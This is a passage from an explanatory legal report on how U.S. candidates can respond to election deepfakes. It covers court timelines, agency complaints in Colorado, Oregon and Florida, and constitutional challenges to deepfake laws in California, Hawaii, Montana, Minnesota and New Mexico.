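| 12 | Thu., Oct. 22 | The ad appears; the campaign saves it and sends a demand letter | 15% | 25% |
| 11 | Fri., Oct. 23 | The deadline passes; the candidate files late in the day | 18% | 28% |
| 10 | Sat., Oct. 24 | The court is closed; the ad keeps running | 20% | 32% |
| 9 | Sun., Oct. 25 | The court is closed | 22% | 36% |
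| 8 | Mon., Oct. 26 | The assigned judge receives the papers; the sponsor gets notice | 25% | 40% |
| 7 | Tue., Oct. 27 | The judge hears both sides | 27% | 44% |
| 6 | Wed., Oct. 28 | The ruling on the declaration is due | 30% | 48% |
| 5 | Thu., Oct. 29 | The candidate sends the ruling to reporters, stations and platforms | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | Fri., Oct. 30 | Her own ad about the ruling starts | 36% | 58% |
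| 3 | Sat., Oct. 31 | Both ads run | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | Sun., Nov. 1 | Both ads run | 43% | 69% |
| 1 | Mon., Nov. 2 | Last full day of campaigning | 46% | 74% |
| 0 | Tue., Nov. 3 | Election Day | 50% | 80% |

If the candidate wins the court order six days before the election, almost half of Arizona's ballots are already in. Voters cast about half of those before the deepfake appeared, so it couldn't have affected them. The ballots at greatest risk are the roughly 24% of the total cast between the ad's release and the ruling. In the state where half of voters vote early, that figure is about 15%. People who haven't voted yet have a chance to hear about the ruling first, though many won't.

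The demand letter delays her by two days. If she had filed on Thursday and the judge had received the papers that afternoon, the ruling would have been due on Monday, because the weekend doesn't count. In Arizona, about another 9% of ballots come in between Monday and Wednesday. When a deepfake appears this late, she should send the letter and file the lawsuit on the same day.

A candidate who needs a preliminary injunction instead will probably run out of time. A recent Montana case suggests how long one can take, although the plaintiff there was a political committee suing to block the state's deepfake law. The committee asked for a preliminary injunction on July 17, and the judge held a hearing on August 21 and issued an order on September 16, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. That took 61 days, though the committee had asked only for a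 decision by September 25. If the Arizona candidate's motion reached the judge on October 26 and took as long, she would get a ruling on December 26.

A judge willing to stop political speech after a short hearing could issue a temporary restraining order in the same week as Arizona's declaration. The sponsor would then have until Tuesday to persuade an appeals court to lift it. Meanwhile, the candidate can release the unaltered footage on the first afternoon, when about three-quarters of Arizona's voters have not yet voted.

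## Complaining to an election agency instead

In some states, a candidate who can't afford a lawsuit, or who doubts that a judge will act before the election, can complain to an agency. Complaints go to the secretary of state's office in Colorado and Oregon, and to an elections commission in Florida. A complaint costs little and requires no court filing. If the agency accepts it, state employees collect the evidence and state lawyers present the case.

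More people can complain than can sue. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Enforcement* (2024), "any person who believes" that an ad broke the state's deepfake rules may file a written complaint. A supporter or party official can therefore start a case while the candidate keeps campaigning.

In exchange, the candidate gives up control of the case. When Colorado's Elections Division, part of the secretary of state's office, takes a case to a hearing, the division becomes the complainant, and the candidate can't settle the case, hurry it or choose its arguments. Colorado still lets a candidate depicted in a deepfake sue separately for an injunction and damages.

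### Colorado's procedure

Colorado's deepfake law has no complaint process of its own. It uses the one that the state already had for campaign finance violations, such as unreported donations. A case that goes all the way passes through six steps:

1. Someone files a written complaint that names the sponsor and describes the violation.
2. The division has ten business days for an initial review. It checks whether the complaint is timely and gives enough facts to support a violation. It can then dismiss the complaint, give the sponsor a chance to fix the problem, or investigate.
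3. The division investigates, normally for up to 30 days.
4. If the evidence is good enough, the division files an administrative complaint, which works like a lawsuit inside the agency.
5. A hearing officer hears both sides and issues an initial decision.
6. The deputy secretary of state can review that decision and has the last word within the agency.

The division can't always drop a case it would rather not bring. According to a filing published by the Colorado Secretary of State, the deputy secretary ordered the division to file a case against Colin Larson's campaign and several outside groups that shared a consultant. Larson later asked for his legal fees, which required him to show that the division had lacked substantial justification for the case. The division has a reason to be careful with weak complaints because it may have to pay a sponsor's legal fees.

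Either side can object to a hearing officer's decision by filing written "exceptions", and the deputy secretary can also review it without being asked. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Procedural Order Regarding AHO's Initial Decision* sets out these options in a case the division pursued against a state senate campaign. This stage can take months. In the case against Donna Okray Parman, the parties received the initial decision on October 15, 2024, and the deputy secretary issued the *Final Agency Order* in February 2025.

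A person whose complaint fails can go to court, but this takes even longer. *Ambler v SOS Order* (2026) concerns complaints about party spending. The plaintiff filed the first complaint on October 16, 2024, and the court ruled in April 2026, when voters were already preparing for the next election.

The same office investigates, hears and finally decides these cases, and it is run by an elected politician, who in 2026 was Jena Griswold, a Democrat. A Republican group accused by a Democratic candidate could reasonably worry about bias. The first deepfake case to reach a hearing offers some reassurance, because the hearing officer ruled against both a Democratic senator and the office's own Elections Division.

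### The presumption that AI was used

Colorado's law covers only AI-made content, so the division has to show that the sponsor used AI. The sponsor has the original files and knows who made the ad, while the division may have only a copy from social media. A rule in the Colorado Code of Regulations reduces the division's disadvantage.

The rule presumes that AI created or altered the ad if the division decides in its initial review that the complaint alleges a potential violation and the sponsor fails to offer "substantial evidence" of how it made the ad. A designer's working files or the original photograph might be enough, but a bare denial probably isn't.

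The presumption alone is enough evidence of AI use for the division to file an administrative complaint. The sponsor can rebut it at any time, and it disappears once the sponsor appears at a hearing and answers the complaint. The division then has to prove with ordinary evidence that the sponsor used AI. The rule mainly prevents a sponsor from ending an investigation by refusing to answer questions.

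The presumption doesn't help with any other part of the case. The division must still show that the ad was realistic enough to be a deepfake and that it ran inside the pre-election window. The presumption also doesn't affect whether the ad was satire.

The same regulation defines "candidate" to include current officeholders and people running for federal office, as long as the ad reaches Colorado voters. A congressional candidate can therefore use the procedure, although the ad's sponsor could argue that federal campaign law overrides it.

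### Cathy Kipp's complaint

Kipp, a Democratic state senator from Fort Collins, was running for reelection in 2026. In April, the Senate debated whether to ask voters to let the state keep tax revenue it would otherwise have to refund. Republicans called this a tax increase, and Kipp disagreed. CBS News Colorado's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video* reported that the Independence Institute made its video in response to her remarks in that debate.

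The video appeared in June and shows Kipp as a grocery clerk keeping a customer's change. The fake Kipp says in a harsh voice that management will use the money to fund education. A narrator then asks how it is fair for Proposition NN, the ballot measure that came from Kipp's bill, to keep people's tax refunds forever.

Kipp complained to the secretary of state on August 5, the first day of the 90-day window before the general election. She said the video lacked the disclosures the law requires. An office spokesperson told Colorado Newsline that it was the first complaint filed within the period when the office could consider one, which suggests that earlier complaints had been filed outside that period.

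| Date in 2026 | Days after the complaint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | | The institute posts the video |
| August 5 | 0 | Kipp complains |
| August 19 | 14 | The division decides to investigate |
| August 24 | 19 | The video is still online |
| September 18 | 44 | Deadline for the investigation |
| November 3 | 90 | Election Day |
| November 25 | 112 | Focal News reports the dismissal |

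The division took all ten business days allowed for its initial review. In September it took up the case against the institute, writing that AI deepfakes "sow confusion and distrust in government and media". It also concluded that the institute had left out the clear and conspicuous disclaimer the law requires. This official finding was the most useful thing Kipp got from the procedure, because she could quote it before the campaign ended.

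By taking the case, the division also accepted that it could pursue a video posted well before August 5. This supports the view that a sponsor who leaves an old deepfake online is still displaying it when the window opens. But taking the case wasn't a ruling on that point, and the case ended on a different question.

The case was before Macon Cowles, a hearing officer for the secretary of state, whose decisions don't bind any court. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) nevertheless described the dispute in October as precedent-setting.

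#### Why the hearing officer dismissed it

Cowles agreed with the division that the small, three-second disclaimer was deficient. He dismissed the case anyway because Colorado's law exempts satire and parody, and an exempt video needs no disclaimer. The statute doesn't define either word, so he had to decide what they cover.

According to Focal News, one of the division's two arguments against the exemption was that the video's purpose was express political advocacy. This argument is weak because political satire usually tries to persuade people. If advocacy disqualified a video, the exemption would protect almost nothing that a campaign or advocacy group produces.

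The division also argued that the video didn't parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. This argument is better, since a parody normally imitates its target. But the institute was responding to a real speech, and a cashier who keeps the change to pay for schools is a recognizable, if unfair, version of the policy Kipp had sponsored.

David Lane, the institute's lawyer, replied that no reasonable person would think the events in the video were real. His position was easier to defend, because few people who know that Kipp is a state senator would believe that she also works at a checkout and refuses to give customers their change. Any viewers who didn't know who she was had little reason to think worse of a senator they couldn't identify.

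Cowles's decision therefore seems right for this video, but it gives little guidance about a more realistic one. If the institute had shown Kipp at a podium saying she wanted to keep everyone's refund, its argument that nobody would believe the scene would have been much weaker. Montana's regulator had reached a similar result in August about the pride-flag mailers, according to HLLI.

Nobody can file the complaint against the institute again. The division could still ask the deputy secretary to review the dismissal, but no such request had become public by early December. Two other deepfake complaints were awaiting review when Focal News published its report. The rulings on them may show whether Cowles's approach protects more believable videos.

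#### Whether she could have had an answer sooner

News that the complaint against the institute had been dismissed came 112 days after Kipp filed it and 22 days after the election. Voters had approved Proposition NN, which the institute opposed.

Kipp may have been able to complain earlier. Colorado's law also applies in the 60 days before a primary, and the primary was on June 30. The institute posted the video in June, so it was probably within that period. If she was on the primary ballot and had complained by June 30, the same 112 days would have ended by October 20, two weeks before the election.

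Even so, the result would probably have been the same, and the institute could have announced in October that the state had dismissed her complaint. A candidate whose opponent has a good satire defense may be better off with an open investigation than a quick decision.

### Why late complaints miss the election

Kipp's case moved quickly by the division's standards. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Complaint Detail* (2026) records a complaint about unreported contributions in Greeley, filed on February 27, 2026. The division sent a notice of its initial review on March 11, announced an investigation on May 6 and filed an administrative complaint on June 5, 98 days after the original complaint. Kipp's case was due to reach that stage after 44 days.

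A case against Senator Michael Bennet, who was running for governor, took longer. Alyssa Holladay filed a complaint on September 24, 2025, accusing his Senate campaign of improperly paying for travel tied to the governor's race. The division began investigating on March 31, 2026, more than six months later. The Denver Gazette's *Bennet campaign finance case delayed again as Colorado Elections Division amends complaint* (2026) reported that the public hearing wouldn't take place until after the June 30 primary, so voters had to choose a nominee without knowing whether the accusation was true.

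However, delay by the agency doesn't necessarily end a case against a sponsor. Bailey (2025), answering for Citizens for NO New Debt, asked for dismissal, arguing that the division had missed its deadlines. The hearing officer refused three weeks later in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*.

These deadlines limit how late a useful complaint can be. If the division takes its full ten business days and then 30 more days, a case takes about 44 days to reach a hearing officer. On that schedule, someone had to complain by about September 20 for the case to get there before Election Day 2026. This rules out roughly the second half of the 90-day window, when deepfakes are hardest to answer and most people vote.

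Suppose a deepfake appears in Colorado on October 22, 12 days before the election, as in the Arizona example above. The candidate complains that afternoon. The division's initial review is due on November 5, two days after the election. The division can finish sooner, but the schedule doesn't require it to.

### Oregon and Florida

A complaint in Oregon produced a quicker result, though not because of anything the agency did. Julia Brim-Edwards, a Multnomah County commissioner, was running for county chair. The political action committee Don't Rank Julia posted a photograph of her on its website and Instagram without an AI disclosure. The photograph resembled a frame from a 2023 television interview, but in the committee's version she looked older, grayer and unhappy, and the leaves behind her had turned brown.

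Bobbie Regan, a political consultant who had donated to Brim-Edwards, complained to the secretary of state on October 19, 15 days before the election. The next day, the committee took the photograph off its website after a reporter asked about the complaint, according to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026). The photograph was still on Instagram on October 21.

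The committee's defense shows why Colorado's presumption could matter. Diane Goodwin, one of the committee's main donors, said the volunteer who designed the website had told her the photograph was "edited in Photoshop, not AI". The volunteer wanted to remain anonymous. OPB found data in the file indicating that the image was made with Google AI, and two detection programs also classified it as AI-generated. Both accounts could be true, because Photoshop has offered Google's image models since 2025.

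In Colorado, the committee would have had to produce more than a secondhand statement from an unnamed volunteer. Otherwise the division could have presumed that the image was made with AI and then considered the harder question of whether an unflattering change to a real photograph makes it a deepfake.

Oregon's maximum penalty is $10,000, a large sum for a small committee in a county race. But a fine imposed after the election comes too late to correct the impression voters formed in October. The reporter's telephone call helped Brim-Edwards more within a day than the penalty could have by Election Day.

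Florida's AI disclaimer law tries to solve the timing problem by letting anyone complain to the Florida Elections Commission and directing the commission to write rules for expedited hearings. The law doesn't define "expedited" in days. Under the commission's ordinary procedure, the accused has 14 days to respond before the staff decide whether the complaint is legally sufficient. Unless the commission shortens that period, a complaint about an ad released 12 days before an election would still be at this first step when the polls closed.

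The commission handles civil cases only, so a prosecutor would have to bring any misdemeanor charge, as with Vikki Goodwin's complaint in Texas.

### What an agency can order

The usual penalty is a fine. If Cowles had ruled against the Independence Institute and it had only posted the video on its own accounts, Colorado's minimum fine would have been $100 for each violation. If the institute had spent $20,000 promoting the video, the minimum would have been 10% of that, or $2,000. Cowles could have imposed a larger fine in either case, but Kipp would have gained only a finding that the institute broke the law.

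A correction would help a candidate more, and Colorado's procedure could allow one early. In the Greeley case, the division gave the accused groups an "opportunity to cure" 12 days after the complaint. A group cures a missing finance report by filing it, and curing a deepfake violation could mean adding the required disclaimer or deleting the video. The division doesn't appear to have settled whether sponsors can cure a deepfake violation, and in Kipp's case it moved straight to an investigation.

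The division has good reasons to offer sponsors the chance to correct an ad. A sponsor who fixes an ad in August has done what the law requires, and voters benefit before they receive their ballots. But a sponsor could run every deepfake unlabeled until someone complained, then add the disclaimer without paying anything. The division could reduce that problem by allowing corrections only for a first violation.

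Maryland's election administrator can publish a correction herself, but not about a candidate's fake confession, because that power covers only false information about voting.

Removing a political ad almost always requires a judge. Florida's commission and New Mexico's ethics commission can ask a court for an injunction, but in Colorado the candidate has to request one herself. The Colorado Elections Division's standard complaint, such as a September 2025 example published by the Secretary of State, asks for penalties and any other relief the hearing officer considers appropriate. That request doesn't give the hearing officer the power to take down an ad, and a hearing officer who tried would face an immediate challenge.

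The US Supreme Court has been even warier of officials who suppress speech than of judges who do. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a state film board could block a film only under a procedure that required the board to go to court promptly and prove its case. An agency that wanted to remove campaign ads would need a similar procedure, and would then face the same delays as a candidate who sues.

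Agencies also have to be careful with informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors notices listing books it considered objectionable and mentioning possible prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship. An agency can tell a sponsor that someone has complained and explain what the disclaimer law requires. If it threatens a sponsor with penalties to get a lawful parody taken down, the sponsor could sue the agency.

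## When the deepfake law itself is challenged in court

A campaign or satirist accused of breaking a deepfake law can argue that the ad was legal, or that the law is unconstitutional. The second argument has mostly succeeded. By early December 2026, federal judges had ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. A judge in Minnesota had refused to block that state's ban, and a suit in New Mexico was pending. All these rulings come from trial courts, so judges in other cases may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them.

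### How a challenge begins

The challenger sues the officials who enforce the law, not the candidate who complained about the ad. In Montana, for example, the defendants were the attorney general, a county attorney and the commissioner of political practices, who regulates campaigns.

The challenger first needs *standing*, a personal stake in the dispute. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the US Supreme Court let a group challenge Ohio's law against false campaign statements before the group had been prosecuted. The group planned to keep making its statements, and a congressman had already filed a complaint about them. A candidate who files a complaint about a deepfake can therefore give her opponent standing to challenge the law she is using.

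Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), a federal judge usually won't interrupt an ongoing state prosecution, so the defendant has to raise the First Amendment in the state case. A sponsor sued by a candidate in state court can also raise the First Amendment there as a defense. A separate federal lawsuit works best for someone who faces a threat of prosecution but no charges.

Most challengers ask for a preliminary injunction. They have to meet the same four-part test as a candidate, but it is much easier for them because once they show that the law is probably unconstitutional, they usually satisfy the other parts too. In the U.S. District Court, E.D. California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Judge John Mendez reasoned that losing free-speech rights even briefly is irreparable harm, and that preventing a constitutional violation is always in the public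 interest.

That case also moved quickly. Christopher Kohls sued on September 17, 2024, the day California's governor signed the law. He won his injunction without a hearing 15 days later, 34 days before the presidential election.

### Strict scrutiny in *Kohls v. Bonta*

Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan". In July 2024 he posted one labeled as a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, in which an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's post sharing it drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an ad like this should be illegal. Within two months he signed AB 2839, which restricted people who distribute deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which regulated platforms.

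AB 2839 made it illegal to knowingly distribute, with malice, a realistic fake of a candidate that was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law applied for 120 days before an election and, for some content, such as fakes of voting machines, also applied for 60 days afterward. The Babylon Bee, a satire website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, later joined Kohls's case. Judge Mendez issued his final judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025) on August 29, 2025.

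He first found that the law singled out speech by its content, because it applied only to false speech about candidates, election officials and voting. It also favored one viewpoint by banning fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that made her look good. And it treated speakers differently, since candidates who faked themselves could use a disclaimer, while Kohls could use one only if his video was satire. Both sides agreed that such a law had to pass at least strict scrutiny.

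California argued that AB 2839 resembled laws against defamation and fraud, which courts have long allowed. Mendez disagreed. Defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputations, but AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it counted harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury. A lie alone isn't enough to justify a ban, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

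Mendez thought AB 2839 differed from defamation law most in who could sue. He wrote that it let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". Any recipient of a deceptive video could seek an injunction and damages, even from someone who had only republished it, whereas a defamation plaintiff has to be the person whose reputation suffered.

Mendez next found that California had a compelling interest, accepting evidence that deepfakes can influence how people vote and whether they trust the result. One example was the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, which told people not to vote.

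California lost on the last step, the least restrictive means test, which requires a state to show that milder measures would fail, not just that they would be less convenient. Mendez named several alternatives, which were existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, a narrower statute, public education, and fact-checking. California's expert said deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to answer them. The plaintiffs' expert replied that X's Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok were already answering deepfakes at scale. The state had the burden of proof, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that these alternatives wouldn't work.

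He conceded that AB 2839 could lawfully apply to some videos, such as defamatory ones. The law was still invalid, because a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it.

#### The disclaimer and the vague wording

AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer that stayed on screen for the whole video, in letters as large as the largest other text. A disclaimer that size would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez compared it with the warning label in a case about soda ads, where a federal appeals court had objected to the label taking up 20% of the ad.

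The state replied that these plaintiffs had nothing to fear, because obvious parody doesn't pass for an authentic recording. But its lawyers had told the court in 2024 that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. At the later hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered that video, which had prompted the law. Mendez held that the law was too vague for people to follow. His example was a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, which would please some voters and anger others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate.

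In October 2024, Mendez left only one part of the law in place, a requirement that audio-only recordings carry a spoken disclaimer at the start, at the end and every two minutes. He thought this was reasonable, but in August 2025 he struck it down with the rest. He objected that the parts the state wanted to save applied only to particular speakers, such as candidates portraying themselves, instead of requiring labels on deceptive content generally. This suggests that a broader labeling rule might have had a better chance of surviving.

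#### Who the judgment protects

The October 2024 order barred state officials from enforcing almost all of AB 2839 against anyone, but the final judgment covers only the three plaintiffs. The change is probably due to *Trump v. CASA*, decided between the two in June 2025, in which the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions protecting people outside the case.

Anyone else accused under AB 2839 could cite Mendez's opinion, but would have to persuade another judge to follow it. The judgment applies to state officials and people working with them, but not to private citizens who sue under the law on their own.

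No appeals court was known to have ruled on AB 2839 by early December 2026. The legislature decided in September to rewrite the section, which makes an appeal less useful because judges may see little point in ruling on wording that the state has replaced.

#### The platform law

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 earlier that month. The law would have made large social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Musk's X Corp. had sued alongside the satirists.

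The decision rested on Section 230 and did not address the free-speech arguments, as The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news outlet, explained. That makes the problem harder for a legislature to fix, because California can redraft its own law if it restricts too much speech but has no power to change a federal statute.

### Hawaii's disclosure rule

AB 2839 prohibited deepfakes for most speakers. Hawaii's Act 191 allowed them with a disclaimer, but it still failed in court. The Babylon Bee challenged the law, and in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park found that it discriminated by content and speaker and violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments, according to The Washington Times (2026).

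Her reasoning was close to Mendez's. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes her objection that Act 191 required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm to a candidate, while defamation and fraud typically require actual harm. The risk standard was a serious weakness because nearly every attack ad creates some risk to its target's chances. *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, agreed that the law did too little to protect political satirists.

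### Montana's pride-flag mailers

The Montana case began with three complaints. Before the June primary, Accountability in State Government, a committee run by former legislator Dan Bartel, mailed voters altered photographs of Republican legislators. The pictures showed pride flags, oversized buttons with preferred pronouns and, in one mailer about a gas tax, money pouring out of a gasoline pump. Drew reported in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the legislators said the committee had sent hundreds of the mailers in violation of the state's deepfake law.

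One complaint was dated April 20, 2026. Nine days later, the commissioner, Christopher Gallus, wrote to Bartel about it and set a deadline for a response. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6. Violations can lead to criminal prosecution as well as civil penalties, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI). The law firm represented Bartel and the committee, and had also represented Kohls.

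Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (HLLI)'s *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed four days before the hearing, used the three complaints as evidence that the law threatened its clients' speech and cited the Hawaii ruling. On August 20, the day before the hearing, Gallus declared that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. According to HLLI, he called the pictures "humorous or outlandish" and said he needed no more facts. If he needed no more facts, he could have said the mailers were satire in May. HLLI accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling on the law.

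That is a partisan account of his motives. On September 16, Judge Susan Watters held that the plaintiffs had standing and that the late promise of dismissals had not ended the dispute. The ruling makes sense because Bartel was planning new mailers for the general election and Gallus had cleared only the old ones.

Watters found that SB 25 discriminated by content and viewpoint. The viewpoint problem is probably the law's reference to an "intent to injure the reputation of the candidate or party", which treats attacks differently from praise. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found the law too broad, according to AI Challenge Watch. Citing *Trump v. CASA*, she limited her order to Bartel and his committee.

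Lutey reported that the order came 48 days before the election and allowed the planned advertising in legislative races. It also meant that Bartel's committee could mail an AI-altered photograph in October with no disclaimer, while a rival committee that answered with a similar mailer still needed one.

### Minnesota's ban is still in force

Minnesota's prohibition has lasted longer than Montana's disclosure rule, mainly because of who challenged it and when. The prohibition looks more vulnerable of the two, since it carries jail terms and can make a candidate forfeit office.

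Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked for an injunction against Minnesota's law in the fall of 2024. Their brief, from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), quoted Mendez's first ruling nine days after he issued it and argued that the Minnesota law was vague and criminalized protected speech. Judge Laura Provinzino refused the injunction in January 2025. She held that Kohls lacked standing because he labels his videos as parody, which the law doesn't cover. She also found that Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency, 16 months after the law passed. Provinzino didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional.

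Provinzino excluded a statement from the state's misinformation expert, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, because it cited articles that did not exist. Hancock had used AI to help write it.

Kohls and Franson appealed, and X Corp. filed a separate challenge in April 2025 that also relies on Section 230. No order blocking the ban was known as of early December 2026, so a campaign in Minnesota should treat it as enforceable. But if a court rules on the merits, the state will have to address *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota struck down an older state law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions.

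The California and Minnesota cases suggest that a state may avoid a ruling on its deepfake law by saying early and clearly that the law doesn't cover a satirist, though this also gives satirists permission to carry on. In Minnesota, Kohls lost because the law didn't apply to him. California, by contrast, did not dispute his standing and argued that voters might believe his video.

### New Mexico's pending case

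The Babylon Bee next challenged New Mexico's HB 182. It posted content that the law restricts and then sued in August 2026, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo*, a case page from Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group representing the Bee.

HB 182 has two parts, which helps explain why summaries disagree about its pre-election window. One part requires disclaimers on certain AI-generated political ads and, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, applies all year. The other makes it an offense to distribute deceptive media in the 90 days before an election, knowing that it misrepresents someone and intending to mislead voters. The Washington Times (2026) reported that satire is exempt from the offense but that some satire still needs the disclaimer.

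In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), the Bee asks the court to stop the state ethics commission from enforcing the disclaimer rule, either entirely or only against the Bee's posts. The second option would leave the rule in place for ordinary campaign ads. No ruling was known as of early December.

### The case for the states

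Judges Mendez, Park and Watters all accepted that states have a compelling interest in protecting elections, but the states lost because of how they pursued that interest. After the first California ruling, a spokesperson for Newsom told Fortune (2024) that satire was "alive and well in California" and that the state was confident courts would uphold its power to regulate misleading deepfakes.

Mendez's faith in the alternatives is questionable. Defamation suits rarely bring relief before the vote. Counterspeech also looks weaker than he assumed, because Clark and Lewandowsky later found that warnings don't fully undo a deepfake's effect. A state that presented this evidence in court would have a better record than California did. But the same experiments also cast doubt on disclaimers, which are a kind of warning.

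Timing may be the states' best argument. In 2024, Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's line that the remedy for false speech is more speech "if there be time" to expose it. AB 2839 applied for 120 days, which included long periods when a reply was possible. A law limited to the final week or two would fit Brandeis's condition much better, though it would miss many early voters.

States can also point out that a disclaimer burdens speech less than a ban. Mendez wrote in 2024 that a labeling requirement could be constitutional if it were narrow enough. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers about who paid for a political ad. It applied *exacting scrutiny*, a less strict test that requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest.

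An AI disclaimer is a harder case than a sponsor's name because it comments on the message instead of identifying the speaker, and a label such as "this video has been manipulated" can make viewers trust the sponsor less. In 2025 Mendez refused to apply the gentler test to satire, saying that even a pure transparency law faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

### Would a narrower law survive?

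Arizona's SB 1359 and California's AB 2355 are narrower than AB 2839 in different ways. AB 2355 was already law when Mendez issued his first order, and the order did not affect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). No court is known to have ruled on either law. The table applies the main objections from *Kohls* to each.

| Feature | AB 2839 | Arizona SB 1359 | AB 2355 |
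|---|---|---|---|
| Treats damaging and flattering fakes differently | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lets any recipient sue | Yes | No | No |
| Requires satire to carry a disclaimer | Yes | No | Yes, if it looks real |
| Disclaimer size in a video | As large as the largest other text | Not specified | 4% of the screen's height or width for outside groups |
| Depends on a prediction of harm | Yes | No, but requires intent to injure | No |

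Arizona's law avoids several of AB 2839's faults. But it requires an intent to injure a candidate's reputation, so it restricts only attacks, much like Montana's law. This requirement narrows the law and also leaves it open to the charge of viewpoint discrimination.

Arizona could reply that defamation law also covers only damaging falsehoods and isn't considered viewpoint discrimination. SB 1359 is closer to defamation than SB 25 is, because carelessness about whether a picture is fake isn't enough to violate it. But it doesn't require actual harm, which both Mendez and Park thought mattered. Based on the rulings so far, a challenger would have a slightly better than even chance of winning.

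AB 2355 is in a stronger position. It applies to flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, and only to political committees, which already have to put notices on their ads. In *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states applied exacting scrutiny to Alaska's rules on political ad disclaimers and refused to block them. A judge could treat AB 2355 as a similar rule and uphold it for most ads.

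The law still has two weaknesses. It requires committees to label realistic satire, so a committee could win an exception for its own satirical ad even if the rest of the law survived. Committees could also argue that the law covers too little, since it doesn't apply to supporters' videos like those in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Courts are suspicious of speech laws that leave out much of the problem they are meant to solve.

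Mendez suggested narrower laws. California could punish only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could restrict false statements about when, where and how to vote, which are easy to check. Or it could allow lawsuits only by candidates who suffered real harm.

The first two options would not help a candidate shown taking a bribe. The third would, but it requires proof of actual harm to a campaign, and there is little evidence of that until the votes are counted. A state that followed this advice closely would have a law that was more likely to survive a court challenge but much less useful in the weeks before an election.

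A disclosure rule for paid ads seems the better compromise. To answer the objections in these cases, it would cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, exempt satire even when it is unlabeled, and require a disclaimer that leaves most of the screen free. If it allowed private suits at all, only the depicted candidate could sue. A judge could still apply strict scrutiny to any compelled notice and strike the rule down.

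California, Hawaii, Montana and Arizona are all in the Ninth Circuit. If that federal appeals court ruled on one of these laws, its decision would guide judges in seven of the 31 states: Arizona, California, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington.

### What a candidate can still enforce

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who the ruling protects | What a depicted candidate can still use |
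|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Held unconstitutional, then rewritten | Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert | A suit under AB 730 or a complaint under AB 2355 |
| California AB 2655 | Blocked under Section 230 | The platforms that sued | A request under the platform's own rules |
| Hawaii Act 191 | No longer in effect | Anyone who posts a deepfake | The 2026 rule on consent in ads, or defamation law |
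| Montana SB 25 | Preliminary injunction | Bartel and his committee | A complaint against any other sponsor |
| Minnesota's ban | In force, under challenge | Nobody | A suit for an injunction |
| New Mexico HB 182 | In force, under challenge | Nobody | A complaint to the ethics commission |

In Montana, whether the law helps a candidate depends on who sponsored the mailer. A legislator attacked by Bartel's committee in October 2026 could not get the state to act under SB 25, whatever the mailer showed. If a different committee had sent the same mailer, she could have complained, but the sponsor would have cited Watters's opinion in response. Officials who expect to lose a constitutional case, and perhaps pay the other side's legal fees, have good reason not to pursue such a complaint.

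A ruling in one state also gives sponsors elsewhere an argument to copy. A candidate suing under Washington's law should be ready for the sponsor to cite *Kohls*. She could respond that Washington lets only the depicted candidate sue. The size of the disclaimer would be harder to defend, because Washington's rule is close to the one Mendez rejected. If she also sued for defamation or misuse of her likeness, she would still have a case if the judge refused to enforce the deepfake law.

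### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

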